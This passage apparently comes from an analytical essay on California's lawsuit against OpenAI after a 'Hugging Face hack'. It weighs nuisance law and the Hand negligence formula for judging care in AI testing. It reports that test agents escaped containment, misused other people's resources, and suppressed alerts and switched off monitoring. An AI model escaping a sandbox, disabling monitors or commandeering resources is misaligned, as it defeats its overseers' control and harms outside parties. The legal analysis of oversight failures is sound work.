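Attorney General Rob Bonta filed California's own suit on 16 November. The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, but it does not cite SB 53. The suit therefore relies mainly on older, more general law, although the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful business practices could in principle let the state allege violations of other statutes.

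A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. The usual examples are a polluted stream or a blocked road, but California courts have applied the idea more widely. They held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was dangerous. The companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Attorney General Bonta makes a roughly similar argument about OpenAI's tests. His office says the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's "unsafe experiments".

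The state's main allegations, which OpenAI has not yet had to answer in court, are that the company:

- removed safeguards from experimental models that it knew to be dangerous, and tested them in a flawed environment;
- missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources;
- told the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its own internal policies;
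- lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, by its own admission to the state;
- obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as blaming a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to end the danger, change its practices, and pay civil penalties. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants the company to give up any profits from those practices.

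OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

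The point about other developers is not much of a legal defence, since the tug owner in 1928 could have said the same about radios. It is better evidence of how hard the problem is, because if several careful companies failed to contain their agents, the known methods may not have been good enough. It also matters for the remedy, because an order against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, and its competitors could carry on as before unless they feared being sued next.

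Bonta had already obtained binding security commitments from OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025, including a committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico article. This committee resembles the board committee in the Joint Commitment, except that the state can enforce the requirement. The break-in happened anyway, so making a committee compulsory is not sufficient to prevent one.

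### Whether a court can judge reasonable care without settled norms

Hand later suggested a way of judging care that does not depend on custom. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), another case about a barge, he proposed that a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

B < P × L

In practice, *P* has to be the amount by which the precaution would reduce the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that round-the-clock monitoring of test agents costs $3 million a year and that a break-in would cause $100 million of damage. If monitoring would cut the yearly chance of a break-in from 10 to 2 percent, a company that goes without it is negligent, because monitoring would prevent an expected loss of $8 million a year. The company is not negligent if monitoring would cut the chance only to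 8 percent, since the $2 million prevented is less than the cost of monitoring.

To apply the formula, a court still needs someone who knows how well monitoring works. Experts could probably have agreed about a tug's radio, but they may disagree widely about monitoring AI agents, partly because the agents can interfere with it. Boone notes that the complaint cites OpenAI's own October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off.

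Some parts of the California case look much easier than that. A court can decide whether employees raised warnings and managers ignored them without a theory of AI safety. Duball recounts a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had voiced concerns about the models' cybersecurity months before the attack, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. Computer security specialists have also been isolating and monitoring dangerous software for decades, so a judge can borrow norms from that field even though AI developers have not settled their own.

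Other parts are hard. Bonta objects that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models, but developers have to do this to find out what a model can do, as Anthropic did in its 2025 trial on biological weapons. If a court treated the removal of safeguards as unreasonable in itself, companies might test less and know less about their models. The better question is how well developers must contain a model while its safeguards are off. No published framework gives an answer that a court could simply adopt, since the companies still disagree about how to measure capability.

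Courts also have limits that more expert evidence would not remove. They mostly act after someone is hurt, and a case like this can take years. If the state wins, a judge might have to supervise a changing research programme with the help of outside assessors, and the Federal Trade Commission's experience with Facebook shows that assessors can approve a programme while it is failing. Juries in different states may reach different conclusions about the same practice. These limits are good reasons to prefer a regulator with its own specialists, but not to wait for the industry to settle its norms before applying any law.

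For the lawsuits, the binding law is California's general law on business practices, nuisance and hacking, as applied to AI testing.

1. Did norms exist before the law? Not for AI, because the general laws are much older than the technology. By July 2026 developers did test their models in sandboxes, and they could draw on older norms in computer security.
2. Were the norms settled? No. Several leading companies failed to contain their agents, and they had no common standard for how closely to watch them.
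3. What brought the law about? The statutes had other origins. The break-in, and what the state considers a lack of cooperation afterwards, led California to apply them to OpenAI.
4. Did the law work? It is too early to tell. The threat of liability did not prevent the break-in, and neither suit has produced a ruling on what a developer has to do.
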